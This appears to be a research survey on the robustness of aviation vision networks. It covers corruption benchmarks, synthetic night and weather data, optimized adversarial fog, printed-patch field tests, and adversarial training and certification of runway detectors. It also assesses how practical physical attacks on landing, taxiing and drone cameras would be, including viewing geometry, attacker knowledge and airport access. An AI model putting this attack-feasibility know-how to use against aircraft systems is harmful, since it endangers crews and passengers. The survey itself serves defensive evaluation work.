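The researchers then fine-tuned each detector on corrupted training images and tested it on 10,641 images from real flights of two drones, some in light rain, under cloud or in intense light.

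| Detector | Clear images | Average, corrupted | Sensor noise | Real flights | Real flights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 37.3 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 18.3 | 24.8 | 30.4 |
| YOLOX | 69.3 | 43.8 | 20.2 | 32.7 | 37.9 |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 29.7 | 8.2 | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 35.7 | 9.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
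| DETR | 58.7 | 26.1 | 6.3 | 33.4 | 39.1 |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 38.9 | 42.3 |

(The paper's text gives YOLOv5's corrupted average as 51.4, not 53.5.)

Fine-tuning improved every detector on the real flights, by 4.8 points on average, while the average score on clear images fell by only about one point. Scores had dropped 28.6 points between the original dataset and the real flights, so fine-tuning recovered about a sixth of the loss. YOLOv5 recovered about 40%. The comparison does not include detectors given the same amount of extra training on clear images, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself.

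Arsenos and colleagues also argue, with only weak support from their scores, that detectors more robust to corruptions tend to perform better on real flights. Across the eight detectors, the correlation with the real-flight score is 0.59 for the average score on corrupted images and 0.87 for the score on clear images. Eight detectors are too few for precise correlations, but on this evidence the corruption benchmark was no better than an ordinary test at predicting which detector would do well on real flights.

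### Night, new simulators and real footage

Runway detectors have trouble at night because the pavement and its markings mostly disappear and rows of lights take their place. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured how much synthetic images help. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They trained others on images from the X-Plane 12 simulator, half of them night scenes, either alone or together with the real ones. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

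| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic, with a method for aligning the two | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Training on synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, although none of the detectors had trained on a real night image. The best detector still scored 24 points lower at night than by day. The study doesn't report a night score for a detector whose synthetic training images were all daytime scenes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the simulated darkness rather than the larger variety of airports.

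The choice of simulator also matters. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors of the same design on different combinations of the five image sources in LARD 2.0. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source, while the one trained on all five did best on average. Much of the evidence on taxiing, and all the images in AVOIDDS, come from X-Plane, so those results may partly reflect the look of one simulator. More encouragingly, Chigot and colleagues' detector trained only on X-Plane images did as well in daylight as the one trained on real images. But the real images were only 1,000 similar pictures from 19 airports, which made that result easier to achieve.

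A small change in viewpoint can cause a detector to miss runways. LARD 2.0 marks some runways as lying just outside the normal approach limits. A detector trained only on runways inside the limits found 4,632 of 8,178 of these runways, while one trained on both kinds found 7,808.

LARD 2.0 contains only clear weather, but the original *LARD* (2023) included real footage from commercial aircraft, with a separate set of difficult cases. *YOLO-RWY* (2024) describes a runway detector trained on LARD's synthetic images, with simulated weather and blur added. The detector scored 76.0 on synthetic test images, 61.1 on ordinary real footage and 41.3 on the difficult footage. Fine-tuning on real images raised the score on difficult footage to 57.9.

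### How well synthetic weather matches real weather

The best direct comparison comes from road scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests many networks that label every pixel of a street image, and compares their scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on photographs taken in real bad conditions.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
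|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A synthetic average is thus a fair guide to which network performs better in bad conditions in general. It is a poor guide for fog, where the correlation of 0.35 means that the synthetic score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the real score. Pasting pictures of frost over images predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. All these figures concern the ranking of networks, so even a high correlation would not show that a network loses as much accuracy in real snow as in simulated snow.

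*Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) reports that one simulator's standard settings gave little variety in rain, fog and snow, so the researchers used an image model to add variety. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a simulator that can change the light and weather or put birds in front of the runway while keeping the aircraft's path exactly the same, so a tester can trace an error to its cause. They state that its data cannot replace validation on real flights.

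### Optimized fog and resistance to attack

A tester who searches for the worst sun angle can adjust only one or two settings, while an attacker with access to the image can adjust the fog at every pixel. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, tried this on eight networks that classify overhead images by land use. They first blended in random fog, which made up 60% of each pixel, and most of the networks kept more than 90% of their clear-weather accuracy.

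The researchers then used the networks' gradients to adjust the fog pattern without changing its density. The adjusted fog changed the label of 96.8% of the images that the networks had classified correctly in the first dataset and 99.96% in the second. When they optimized the fog on three networks and tried it on others, it succeeded in 52% of cases on the first dataset and 84% on the second.

The attack is close to an ordinary digital perturbation added to a foggy picture, because the paper's settings let the optimization move each pixel by only about ten brightness levels from its value in the plain fog. Nobody could arrange real droplets precisely enough to reproduce it. The simulated fog also has the same strength at every distance, unlike real fog on an approach. No one appears to have published a test of optimized fog or rain against a runway or intruder detector.

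The experiment is still very useful for interpreting corruption scores, because the same networks tolerated dense random fog but failed almost completely when someone chose the pattern. A good corruption score therefore shows that a network can handle the tested disturbances at the tested strengths, but it doesn't bound the damage from a deliberate perturbation, even a much smaller one.

A detector that performs badly under a corruption is also vulnerable to attack, because an attacker can use the corruption itself. Simulated sensor noise cut CenterNet2's average precision from 66.2 to 10.8, so anyone able to alter the camera's images could do at least that much harm with random noise, without knowing anything about the network. Attackers outside the aircraft cannot create fog or darkness, but they can choose when to attack. An attacker with a projector would wait until night, when the runway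 detector trained only on real daytime images already scored 15.2 without any attack.

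## How realistic physical attacks are against aircraft

A physical attack on an aircraft fails unless it meets several conditions. The camera must resolve the pattern from an angle at which the pattern still works, and for long enough to affect the controls. The attacker must know enough about the network to design the pattern, must be able to reach the place where it has to go, and must keep people from noticing and removing it. The network's wrong output must then get through the rest of the system and change what the aircraft does.

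These conditions conflict because a larger pattern is easier for the camera to resolve but also easier for an airport worker to spot.

| Condition | Landing | Taxiing | Detect and avoid | Small drones nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough pixels | Only very close in | Yes | Not at useful range | Yes |
| Viewing angle | About 3 degrees to the ground | About 20 degrees | Varies with both flight paths | The attacker can face the camera |
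| Time in view | Seconds | Seconds per mark | Under 20 seconds | As long as the drone stays |
| Knowledge of the model | Hard to get | Hard to get | Hard to get | Anyone can buy a drone and test it |
| Access | Fenced and inspected | Fenced and inspected | Requires an aircraft | Open |
| People who might notice | Crew, controllers, inspectors | Crew, controllers, inspectors | Crew, if there is one | Operator |
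| Effect on the whole system | Untested | Shown in simulation, with digital changes | Untested | Shown in flight |

### What a landing camera can resolve

Suppose a 2-meter square lies flat near the touchdown point, and an aircraft is 1,000 meters away on a 3-degree path. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, the square's width $w$ and length $h$ in the image are

$$w = \frac{3{,}000 \times 2}{1{,}000} = 6 \text{ pixels}, \qquad h = \frac{3{,}000 \times 2 \times \sin 3^\circ}{1{,}000} \approx 0.3 \text{ pixels}$$

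The shallow angle makes the square look about 19 times shorter than it is. It appears in the image as a faint dash, with less than a third of each pixel's light coming from the square, so all detail along the square's length is lost.

Runway markings are long for the same reason. A threshold bar 30 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers about 5 by 5 pixels from this distance. An attacker's pattern would have to be similarly stretched, and at tens of meters long it would be hard to lay and conceal.

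| Distance | Time to touchdown at 70 m/s | 2 m square, 3,000-pixel focal length | 2 m square, LARD sample camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 43 s | 2 × 0.1 px | 0.6 × 0.03 px |
| 1,000 m | 14 s | 6 × 0.3 px | 1.8 × 0.09 px |
| 500 m | 7 s | 12 × 0.6 px | 3.5 × 0.2 px |
| 280 m | 4 s | 21 × 1.1 px | 6.3 × 0.3 px |

The aircraft covers the last kilometer in 14 seconds, or about 430 frames at 30 frames per second. The pattern only reaches a useful size near the end, when little time is left for a wrong estimate to move the aircraft. If the pattern were visible throughout, 14 seconds would be plenty, since the lane attack on openpilot needed less than a second.

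Motion blur removes more detail, mostly because the aircraft rotates. Flying straight toward a point barely moves it in the image, but if the nose pitches at 2 degrees per second, the whole scene moves at about 105 pixels per second. An exposure of 10 milliseconds then smears the image by one pixel, which is three times as long as the square appears at 1,000 meters. In bright sunlight the exposure would be much shorter and the blur negligible.

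Downsampling can matter even more. If the software shrinks each image to a quarter of its width and height before looking for the runway, the square covers 1.5 by 0.08 pixels. A three-stage system might use the full-resolution image to locate the corners, so the second network could receive detail missing from the first network's input.

By the same calculation, conditions on a taxiway favor the attacker. Even with LARD's wide-angle sample camera, mounted 5 meters above the pavement, a one-meter square on the ground 15 meters ahead covers about 60 by 20 pixels. If the aircraft is taxiing at 5 meters per second, a 10-millisecond exposure blurs the square by only about a pixel.

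### How size and angle affect a patch

A recent simulation suggests roughly how many pixels wide a patch needs to be. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, optimized a 2-meter decal for the roofs of vehicles seen from above. They mainly attacked a network that labels every pixel of the image, with full knowledge of its parameters. When the camera pointed almost straight down, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 meters up, but only 4% from 50 to 63 meters. The camera's focal length implies that the decal was about 47 to 75 pixels wide in the lower range and 23 to 28 in the higher one.

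The attack had therefore nearly stopped working when the decal was still four times as wide in the image as the square in the landing example. With the 3,000-pixel camera, a 2-meter square would not appear 25 pixels wide until the aircraft was 240 meters from touchdown, and even then it would be little more than one pixel long.

The success rate also fell as the viewing angle moved away from vertical, from 29% within 10 degrees to zero in 80 cases beyond 60 degrees. A landing camera views the runway at about 87 degrees from vertical. However, the researchers optimized the decal only for views within 8 degrees of vertical, so the result does not show how well a decal designed for shallow views would work.

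In another of their experiments, printable decals optimized for one image at a time succeeded on all 24 test images, while a single decal optimized for every vehicle and height succeeded on 42% of them. Making one decal work across many images is easier at an airport, because the runway never changes and most aircraft approach it along nearly the same path. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, similarly found that optimizing a patch for many rotations made it mediocre at all of them. Aircraft on final approach are nearly level, so an attacker could skip most of those rotations. But the same researchers found that the patch's scale in the image affected success most, and scale is the attacker's main problem on approach.

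### From digital to printed patches

No patch test on a runway detector has been published, so the overhead studies are also the closest field evidence. In the most successful field test, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches on and around three cars, filmed them from above, and measured how much the patches lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present.

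| Location and patch position | Random pattern, digital | Optimized, digital | Optimized, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

(The paper's text gives a maximum of 85% for the printed patches, but the largest reduction in its table is 80%.)

On the street, the roof patches were almost as effective when printed as they had been digitally. The patches around the cars became much less effective, although they had been stronger in the digital tests. The researchers didn't report results for a printed random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the physical effect came from the optimized design rather than from covering the roof with paper. This uncertainty matters most in the car park, where the model's confidence for two of the three cars fell less than it had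 with a random pattern in the digital tests.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the numbers and frame counts are identical, so the two papers report a single field test. Its digital results help show how much even an unoptimized patch affects detection. A random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimized one cut it to 6%.

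The conditions in this field test favored the attack. As in the other overhead studies, the patches faced the camera and stayed at a fairly constant size, unlike a pattern seen on approach.

### The desert test

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), mostly from the US research organization RAND, got nearly the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert. They fixed printed patches about 1.2 meters square to the Jeep and also laid patches along its route. They shot most of the footage from about 120 meters up in bright sun, and dust and trees sometimes hid the vehicle.

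In digital tests, a small optimized patch reduced one detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, and a large one reduced it to 0.02. A random patch left it at 0.71. In the desert footage, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

The researchers checked for mistakes by photographing the patches up close with a phone, and these caused false detections. A digital patch inserted into the desert footage also worked. This suggests that the problem arose in moving from digital patches to physical ones, and the researchers mainly suspect scale. When they shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its size, the attack stopped working.

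An aircraft 1,000 meters from touchdown flies far enough in 1.5 seconds to change the apparent size of a pattern on the ground by that much, so a patch this sensitive would work only briefly.

The study's main weakness is that a competent attacker would make a less sensitive patch, so the test shows how easily a physical attack can fail but doesn't establish that a better-prepared one would. The researchers used expectation over transformation, the standard method for making patches work at different sizes, on only one patch, and the method did not help. That patch had also been optimized on satellite images in which it spanned 48 meters on the ground, 40 times the width of the printed version.

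RAND's second report on the same Jeep test, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), is slightly less negative about the patches. It says that below about 30 meters they disturbed the detectors, which split the Jeep into two objects. The two accounts are compatible if a split detection does not count as the intended effect. The split is harmless for surveillance because someone still sees that a vehicle is there, but a landing system that split a runway in two would misplace the runway's corners.

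The desert test is a better match for an aircraft camera than Du and colleagues' test because it included changing distance, glare and dust. However, the drone mostly filmed from a much steeper angle than an aircraft camera would on approach. It could also film from any direction, whereas an attacker at a runway knows where the camera will be.

### How much a failed test proves

Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal too, and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles from distances scaled to match real flights. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights. If each of $n$ independent trials fails, the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

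$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 trials, this gives 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test could not distinguish a patch that never works from one that works as often as predicted. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time would take about 300 independent failures. Frames from one video are not independent, so even thousands of frames from a few flights might not be enough.

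The only physical attack that succeeded was in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. That fits the trend with distance, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

In the simulation, the optimized pattern fooled the four object detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an unoptimized decal of the same size. Researchers who leave out such a comparison can credit the pattern with an effect that any object on the roof would have had.

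### What an attacker has to know

Zhang and colleagues at RAND digitally attacked a simple image classifier to measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. The classifier was 73% accurate on clean images.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
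| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy therefore helped only a little. As the researchers note, the classifier worked on tiny images from a standard dataset, which probably made it easy to build a good substitute. A developer's private collection of runway images would be harder to imitate.

Patches can also transfer between models used on drones. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) report success rates in digital tests of up to 80% against the model they optimized the patch for, 75% against copies trained from different starting weights and 78% against other architectures. At least some of those transfers were between two sizes of the same detector, YOLOv5, so the rates would probably be lower against an unrelated model.

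An attacker can buy a consumer drone and try patterns on it until one works. Certified avionics are more expensive and harder to test, because realistic trials require an aircraft and a runway.

### Access, inspection and crews

A landing attack would need large patterns, which inspectors and every crew that lands could easily see. The fences and daily inspections at airports with airline service therefore work best against such patterns, and controllers can close a runway as soon as someone reports a pattern.

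The protection has gaps. An inspector looks for debris, damage and worn paint, and might overlook a small mark that resembles a stain. Even with daily inspections, a mark can stay in place for most of a day. Many small airfields, which light aircraft use routinely, have neither a complete fence nor a control tower. The camera also sees land outside the airport fence, where an attacker could place a pattern, though Du and colleagues' results with patches around cars suggest that patterns beside a target lose much of their effect in practice.

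Pilots are a strong safeguard on approach, at least in good visibility. On a standard instrument approach, they must see the runway or its lights by about 60 meters above the ground, roughly 1,200 meters from touchdown on a 3-degree path. They are therefore looking at the runway before a 2-meter pattern covers more than a few pixels. They would notice the aircraft drifting toward the grass, but might not notice a wrong distance estimate.

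### From a wrong output to a wrong maneuver

Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack succeeded on 99% of frames, a detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video, which is often enough for good software to track it. They assume that errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful when the same patch is in every frame.

The argument also works differently for landing, because a surveillance system only needs to see the target occasionally, while a landing system needs a steady stream of correct estimates. At a 99% success rate, an attack lasting through the final kilometer would leave about four correct frames out of 430, and a filter might reject those four as outliers. If the system detected no runway in the other 426, it could break off the landing. Repeated go-arounds would be expensive and use up fuel, but they are much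 less dangerous than a confident but wrong position estimate.

Research on cars gives reason to doubt attacks tested only on a detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative earlier attacks it tested caused a collision or traffic violation when the complete driving system was running. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around a model of the whole vehicle, the effects increased significantly. The same could happen with aircraft, so even if a simple patch fails in a full simulation, a redesigned one might work.

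### Real incidents

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, using their own vehicles, images or simulators. None of these studies documents a real attack on an aircraft's vision network, and the laser strikes that pilots report are not evidence of one.

The lack of cases in this literature is weak evidence about the future, because crewed aircraft, at least, have had few learned vision models to attack. An attack on a drone might also go unrecognized, since losing a target or drifting off course looks like an ordinary fault, and the owner may never examine the images.

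### Two readings of the evidence

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. They add that an attack is only worth worrying about if nothing simpler would work. For example, someone who wants to defeat a stop-sign detector can put a bag over the sign. By the same logic, an intruder who can reach a runway doesn't need an optimized pattern to disrupt it. Zhang and colleagues also failed to replicate some published attacks and suspect that the original papers showed only their best examples. On this view, access control, short exposure and alert crews make physical attacks on aircraft a small risk.

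The opposing view is that attackers improve. Zhang and colleagues report that the speech recognition attack they tested failed when played through the air, but that during their project other researchers developed one that worked in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. FlyTrap's flights showed that small drones are already vulnerable. The comparison with a bag over a stop sign also overlooks attacks meant to go unnoticed, such as shifting a position estimate, which is not obvious in the way a blocked runway is.

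Shared software makes the second view more worrying for aviation. Suppose a runway handles 300 landings a day and a tenth of the aircraft use the same vision model. Thirty aircraft with that model could fly over the same mark before the next daily inspection. Random faults in those aircraft would be mostly unrelated, but a pattern that fools one copy of the model may fool them all. Zhang and colleagues expect military users to distribute a software fix within hours of developing it. A certified aircraft system with frozen weights would probably take much longer, because the manufacturer has to show that the new version is safe.

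For landings with a crew in good visibility, the first reading is better supported, mainly because of the viewing geometry. The field tests are weaker evidence than their headline results suggest, because none of them used a shallow viewing angle or a pattern designed for one. The second reading fits small drones. Taxiing falls between the two. The camera can see a small mark clearly, and the argument that taxiing is safe depends on fences, inspections and crews, so it loses much of its support if operators remove the crew.

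## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Fences, inspections and alert crews make a physical attack harder to carry out, but they do not make the network less vulnerable to one. Developers can strengthen the network through adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images. They can also try to certify its robustness by proving that no disturbance within a set limit will push the output beyond a tolerance.

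### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on a set of images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker may make, such as every change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel or every pattern that fits inside a patch. The inner problem is the attack from the first section. In practice, the software attacks a batch of images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and repeats this on the next batch with the new weights.

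For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact answer. If a high score $w \cdot x$ is the correct output, the worst change lowers it to

$$w \cdot x - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training therefore has to keep the sum of the absolute weights small. For the million-pixel model in the first section, a change of one brightness level lowers the score by 4.1. To reduce that drop, the model has to rely on a few strong cues and give up many weak ones, even those that help on clean images. Something similar probably happens in real networks, which often lose clean accuracy in adversarial training.

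*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy losses of up to 20% on clean images after adversarial training, and one object detector whose average precision on clean images fell by 36%. It also describes the training as unstable, especially with few images. Adversarial training is also slow. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, every training step needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

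The trained network also resists mainly the kinds of change in $\Delta$, just as a detector fine-tuned on fog and noise becomes robust mainly to fog and noise. Robustness is not guaranteed even within $\Delta$, because the attack used in training can miss the most damaging change.

### The Lancaster runway study

In 2024, Li and colleagues at Lancaster University published an early test of adversarial training on runway images. They reasoned that lane lines resemble runways, so they started with a large network pre-trained on 35,000 road images. They froze its weights and trained a small set of added parameters on pairs of clean and attacked LARD images. Five simulated clients each trained on 2,800 images and shared only their model updates, a method called federated learning.

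The network estimated the distance to the runway and five angles. The researchers averaged the error over all six quantities and, for the attacked images, over seven attack algorithms.

| Test images | Error on clean images | Error on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,221 synthetic | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| 103 real | 26.3% | 29.0% |

The attacks raised the error by 1.9 points on synthetic images and 2.7 points on real ones. For this network, moving from synthetic to real images without any attack raised the error more, by 6.8 points.

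These averages could hide a serious weakness. If six of the attacks raised the error by 1 point each and the seventh by 7.3 points, the average increase would still be 1.9 points. A percentage that mixes a distance with five angles also can't be converted into meters, so it does not show whether the aircraft would reach the runway.

The test also favored the defense, because the researchers used the same algorithm to generate the attacked images for training and testing. They report no attack adapted to the defense. Such an attack would have to account for the randomized normalization (rescaling of internal values) that the network applies to attacked images. An attacker could do this by averaging the gradient over the random choices, as expectation over transformation averages over viewing conditions. The study is therefore mainly of historical interest, as evidence that a runway network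 can learn to resist the kind of attack it trained on.

### ARMOR and defense-aware patches

ARMOR tests adversarial fine-tuning under harder conditions, though on cars seen from above. Wang and colleagues had only 780 training images and 63 test images, all from a fixed camera over a side street. Fine-tuning on this small dataset was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

They replaced it with two simpler steps. They blacked out everything outside the labeled boxes so that the detector could not rely on the background, and they put a patch of random pixels on each car so that the detector learned to recognize partly covered cars. Training on blacked-out images alone made the detector report cars that were not there, so they mixed the ordinary images back in during the last phase.

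The attacker puts a patch on the roof of a car to lower the detector's confidence that a car is there. Transferred patches come from an attack on the original, undefended detector, while defense-aware patches come from a white-box attack on the defended one. The table shows the average confidence after each added step.

| Training | Clean | Transferred patch | Defense-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
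| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| With the final mixed phase (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Blacking out the background helped most against defense-aware patches. With the other defenses tested, including compressing the image and searching it for patches, confidence was only 0.14 to 0.30 against such patches.

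Average confidence may overstate the improvement. Under defense-aware patches, the detector trained with simulated weather had an average confidence of 0.14, but its average precision was still 0.95, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. Its confidence in the cars fell far below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, but the cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture. A lower threshold might have recovered most of them, at least on this one street.

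The researchers then tried five variations of the defense-aware attack. The most effective one started from a random pattern instead of the transferred patch and cut ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, below the threshold. This was a simple change, and a more determined attacker might lower the average further.

ARMOR also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on images from a moving drone over a car park, with a confidence of 0.71 against 0.43 under defense-aware patches. With printed patches on real cars, ARMOR's confidence stayed at 0.75, while the fine-tuned detector's fell to 0.38. But the printed patches were transferred, so nobody has tested a printed patch designed to defeat ARMOR.

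On motion-blurred images without any patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector, which is a serious drawback for a camera on an aircraft. Blacking out the background could also remove useful information from runway images, such as approach lights and the position of a parallel runway. Like the earlier overhead studies, this one measured only detection.

### Calculating an upper limit

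The best attack found gives only a lower limit on the worst possible loss. Certification adds an upper limit, $\bar{L}$:

$$L(f(x+\delta_{\text{attack}}),\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \;\le\; \bar{L}$$

If $\bar{L}$ is acceptable, no attack within $\Delta$ can cause a failure on that image.

The simplest way to get an upper limit is interval bound propagation. It replaces every pixel value with an interval and calculates what interval each neuron can reach, layer by layer. Take a layer that computes $z = Wx + b$, and describe its inputs by the centers $c$ and half-widths $r$ of their intervals. The outputs then have

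$$\text{center} = Wc + b, \qquad \text{half-width} = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the software does the same to both ends of each interval.

Suppose input $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input $x_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Two neurons compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Their intervals are 0.6 to 1.0 and 0 to 0.4, and ReLU changes neither. If the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, the method gives an interval from 0.2 to 1.0.

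Since $h_1 - h_2 = 2x_2$, the true output can only lie between 0.4 and 0.8. The calculated interval is twice as wide because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated, although both depend on $x_1$. If the requirement were an output above 0.3, this network would meet it, but interval bound propagation could not prove it. The excess width tends to grow with each layer. The CROWN method reduces it by expressing the limits as linear functions of the original pixels, so that shared terms can cancel.

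### From edges to overlap

A runway detector outputs the four edges of a box, and the requirement is usually about how much that box overlaps the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU). *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the VerifIoU result in the section on landing. The method uses existing tools to calculate an interval for each edge, then adds a new step that converts these intervals into a guaranteed IoU.

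Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and each predicted edge lies within 5 pixels of the true one. The overlap improves whenever an edge moves toward its true position, so in the worst case every edge sits at one end of its interval. That leaves only 16 boxes to check. The worst of them has all four edges moved inward:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{90 \times 40}{100 \times 50} = 0.72$$

Moving all four edges outward gives 0.76, and shifting the whole box diagonally gives 0.75. The guaranteed minimum is 0.72, because no combination of edge movements gives less.

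Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a much weaker result. It takes the smallest possible overlap, 3,600 square pixels, and the largest possible predicted box, $110 \times 60 = 6{,}600$:

$$\frac{3{,}600}{5{,}000 + 6{,}600 - 3{,}600} = 0.45$$

No single box can be both at once, so 0.45 is a valid lower limit but lower than necessary. If the requirement were 0.5, this image would pass with the exact calculation but not with ordinary interval arithmetic.

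The same calculation shows why distant runways are hard to certify. For a 14-by-5-pixel box, an uncertainty of one pixel per edge lowers the guaranteed IoU to $12 \times 3 / 70 = 0.51$, and a slightly larger uncertainty would fail the requirement.

### Guarantees for a runway detector

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavik's domestic airport, taken in clear weather about 600 to 2,000 meters from the runway. They shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, so the true boxes covered only 70 to 706 pixels. The detector was a small network that always returned one box. The table shows the share of boxes with a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5, computed with CROWN and the exact overlap calculation.

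| Disturbance | Smallest limit | Middle limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (each pixel changes separately) | 97.2% at 0.0004 | 75.0% at 0.0006 | 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| Brightness (all pixels change equally) | 94.4% at 0.004 | 86.1% at 0.006 | 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast | 82.5% at 1% | 58.8% at 2% | 38.1% at 3% |

Both parts of the calculation increased the number of boxes certified. With the smallest noise limit, ordinary interval arithmetic for the overlap would have certified 25.0% of the boxes instead of 97.2%. Plain interval bound propagation through the network certified no boxes. Calculating the overlap took negligible time compared with calculating the edges.

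The certified disturbances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest noise limit is a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes every pixel by a single level. The brightness limits are more useful, but they cover changes of at most two levels, less than a passing cloud would cause.

Adding the corner-finding stage makes the result much weaker. Cohen and colleagues combined their limits with those from another team's study of a corner-finding network. The detector passed on every image with noise up to 0.0002, but the corner network did so only up to $10^{-8}$. The complete chain can tolerate no more noise than its weakest stage, so its limit is at most $10^{-8}$, about 400,000 times smaller than one brightness level.

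Even this figure is optimistic, because the proof covers only small noise in a fixed crop. The corner network receives a crop around the detected box, so if the box moves slightly, the whole crop shifts.

### The Airbus taxi classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) verified a network trained on images of objects, which the researchers cropped from the taxiing portions of video that Airbus had recorded on 400 flights. The network takes a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and labels it as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. Airbus did not intend to use this version in a product.

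They used Marabou, the verifier from the TaxiNet stress test, on the images the network classified correctly. For each disturbance, Marabou either proved that the label stays the same, found a counterexample or ran out of time.

| Disturbance | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 | 139 | 0 |
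| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 of 1,145 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 of 1,145 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 of 1,097 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 of 1,097 | 829 | 254 |

The network was much weaker against noise than against changes in brightness or contrast, partly because of how these changes are defined. Noise up to 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 in either direction. This includes changing every pixel by the same amount, which is a brightness change, so a network can never do worse on brightness than on noise of the same size.

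Marabou searches for the most harmful noise pattern, whereas a camera sensor produces random noise. The noise figures are therefore better evidence about a digital attack than about a poor camera, although Elboher and colleagues connect them with camera sensors and low light. The brightness results apply more directly to normal operation, and they are encouraging because 0.5 is half the full range of pixel values.

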